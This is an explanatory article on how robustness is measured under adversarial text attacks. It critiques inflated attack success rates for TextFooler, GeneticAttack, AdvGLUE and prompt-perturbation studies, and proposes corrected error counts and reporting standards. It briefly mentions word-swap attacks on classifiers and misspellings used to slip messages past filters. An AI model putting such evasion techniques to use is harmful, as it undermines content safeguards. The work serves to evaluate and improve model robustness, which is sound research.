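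Many attacks have a rule that changes must preserve meaning, but the rule is loosely applied. People had rated TextFooler's word swaps below "agree" for preserving meaning. Morris and colleagues tightened its rules without changing its search method. They used people's ratings to set minimum cosine similarities of 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and they added a grammar checker.

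| Dataset | Success with the original rules | Success with the stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (film review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review datasets, average ratings for preserved meaning rose from between 3.05 and 3.41 to about 4 ("agree"). Most of the drop in success came from the rule about single words. Removing that rule raised the stricter attack's success on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

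The lower figures understate the rate of sensitivity errors under this kind of attack, because filters this strict also reject swaps that people would accept. An attacker who could recognize all the harmless swaps would succeed more often than 5 to 15% of the time. The true rate lies somewhere between the two columns. They differ by more than 70 points, so a success rate means little without the rules for which swaps were allowed.

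The looser rules had also led researchers to the wrong conclusion about which attack was better. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than those of GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the original rules and 12.0% to 10.6% with the stricter ones. (It needed more than 40 times as many calls to the model.)

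*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of adversarial examples for several language tasks, used people to check its examples. Automatic filters first discarded about 60 to 80% of the generated examples because they fooled too few other models or changed too many words. Human reviewers then discarded 30 to 40% of the rest because annotators disagreed about the label, and 20 to 30% because the edit had changed the label. So more than half of the examples that passed the filters failed the human check. The benchmark's better-known figure, that around 90% of generated examples change the meaning or mislead annotators, seems to include examples the filters removed, even though an example that fails to fool a second model can still be valid.

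The examples that survived are of mixed quality. AdvGLUE's *The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2)* page shows a harmless typo, "bybble" for "bubble", that changes a model's answer from positive to negative. It also shows "far less funny" rewritten as "far smaller funny", which a reader can probably still recognize as a complaint but hardly anyone would write.

Later audits differ on how many attacks are valid, partly because they measure different things. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates that between 96% and 99% of successful synonym attacks don't preserve the meaning. The estimate is based on people's judgments of individual swaps and assumes that the swaps are independent. If half of all swaps were acceptable and an attack made six, for example, only 1.6% of the finished texts would be acceptable. The paper argues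 that the real share would be even lower, since people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But a strict standard for meaning rejects many texts whose label is the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers still gave the original label to about 72% of the altered reviews they saw, and this is the relevant figure for counting sensitivity errors in sentiment classification.

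Even human checks of whether the label survived give varying results. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) includes a small check on financial news, in which the label survived in 59% of the examples from its own attack and 50% of those from the strongest competing attack. A plain paraphrasing model kept the label every time but fooled the classifier far less often. The paper warns that these percentages vary with the instructions, the dataset and the strictness of the raters, and that no standard procedure exists. If a paper reported a success rate of 80% and the label had survived in 59% of the successful examples, the classifier would have made sensitivity errors on 47% of the inputs.

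Uncorrected success rates are still common in work on large language models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, split prompts into parts such as the role, the task instruction and the output format, then altered one part at a time. They counted an attack as successful if the output lacked the correct answer or, for translations, scored poorly against a reference. One of their five alterations deletes the whole part. Deleting the task instruction from translation prompts succeeded 99 to 100% of the time on all five models. Without a request to translate, there is little reason to expect a translation, and it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

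Two further choices push these rates up. In their main method, Zheng and colleagues keep only the 20% of altered prompts whose text became most improbable compared with the original, which they take as a sign of greater disturbance to the meaning. They also divide by all samples when calculating the success rate, so questions that a model would have got wrong anyway can count as successes. On biomedical questions, control edits that left the meaningful parts alone "succeeded" against GPT-4o 43 to 53% of the time before any filtering, and edits to the role succeeded 40 to 46% of the time. The role edits therefore had no visible effect of their own, even though 46% looks like a high success rate.

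### A corrected count

An invented example shows how to correct a success rate. A researcher takes 1,000 prompts that a model answers correctly and makes one small edit to each. The model changes 400 of its answers. Human readers find that 150 of the new answers are right because the edit changed the correct answer. Of the 600 unchanged answers, 90 should have changed.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Total |
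|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stayed the same | 510 | 250 | 760 |
| Correct answer changed | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The model was wrong on 34% of the edited prompts, with sensitivity errors on 25% and invariance errors on 9%. The usual report would instead give a failure rate of 40%.

The model made a sensitivity error on 250 of the 760 harmless edits, or 33%, and an invariance error on 90 of the 240 edits that changed the correct answer, or 38%. Its greater weakness is therefore missing real changes. The 9% figure is low because most of the edits in the test were harmless, and a test with more edits that changed the answer would have given a higher figure for the same model.

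The uncorrected rate also ranks models in the wrong order. A perfect model would change exactly the 240 answers that needed changing, and its reported failure rate would be 24%. A model that always repeated its first answer would have a reported rate of 0%, even though it was wrong on all 240.

Readers can check random samples of 100 changed answers and 100 unchanged ones instead of reading all 1,000 prompts. This is enough to estimate both error rates to within about 4 percentage points with 95% confidence. They should also check some unedited prompts without knowing which they are, because Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers sometimes disagreed with the original label even on unaltered texts.

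### The case for edit budgets

A limit on edits has advantages over a meaning check. Two groups that count the same units with the same tokenizer will always agree on whether an attack stayed within three edits, but they may disagree on whether it preserved the meaning, since human checks vary so much between papers. Morris and colleagues recommend changing either the search method or the rules in an experiment, but not both, and an edit limit is one of the easiest rules to hold constant. Researchers can then compare how many changed answers different searches find with the same number of edits.

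A limit on edit distance also describes some attackers quite well. Someone using misspellings to get a forbidden message past a filter can make only as many as a reader will tolerate. Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness within a fixed distance a useful benchmark task.

These are good reasons to limit edits when searching for errors, but they don't justify counting every changed answer within the limit as an error. Comparing models this way can favor the worse one, because a model that ignores "not" changes its answer less often than one that understands it.

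Checking meaning also takes less work than it first appears. The true label of an edited prompt doesn't depend on the model, so researchers can reuse the labels for a fixed set of edited prompts with every model they test. Tramèr and colleagues did this with images, having people label one altered set and then using it to test every classifier. Attacks that search for different edits against each model need new labels every time, and for those, labeling a random sample is probably the best most researchers can do.

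### What a sound report contains

A reader can judge a robustness result if the report gives the following:

- The unit of the edit count and, for tokens, the exact tokenizer.
- The permitted edits. "Any insertion" includes "not", and "any synonym from this list" is only as safe as the list.
- The budget, both as a plain count and relative to the length of the prompts.
- A check of the correct answer for samples of both changed and unchanged answers, with the question put to the raters, how often they agreed, and how they judged unedited prompts. If a model does the checking, its own error rate on small edits belongs here too.
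- Sensitivity errors as a share of the edits that kept the correct answer, and invariance errors as a share of those that changed it. Prompts that no longer have a correct answer should be counted separately.

Checking unchanged answers will reveal few invariance errors if the edits are random, because random edits rarely reverse a request. It will reveal none if researchers discard every attempt that failed to change the answer, as an attacker would. To measure this error, researchers need to deliberately include edits that change the correct answer, such as swapped quantities, added negations and reversed roles.

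The report also needs a test of rewordings that take too many edits to fit within a small budget. A budget large enough to include them would also allow edits that reverse the prompt's meaning, so researchers have to write or collect the rewordings separately and have people confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed.
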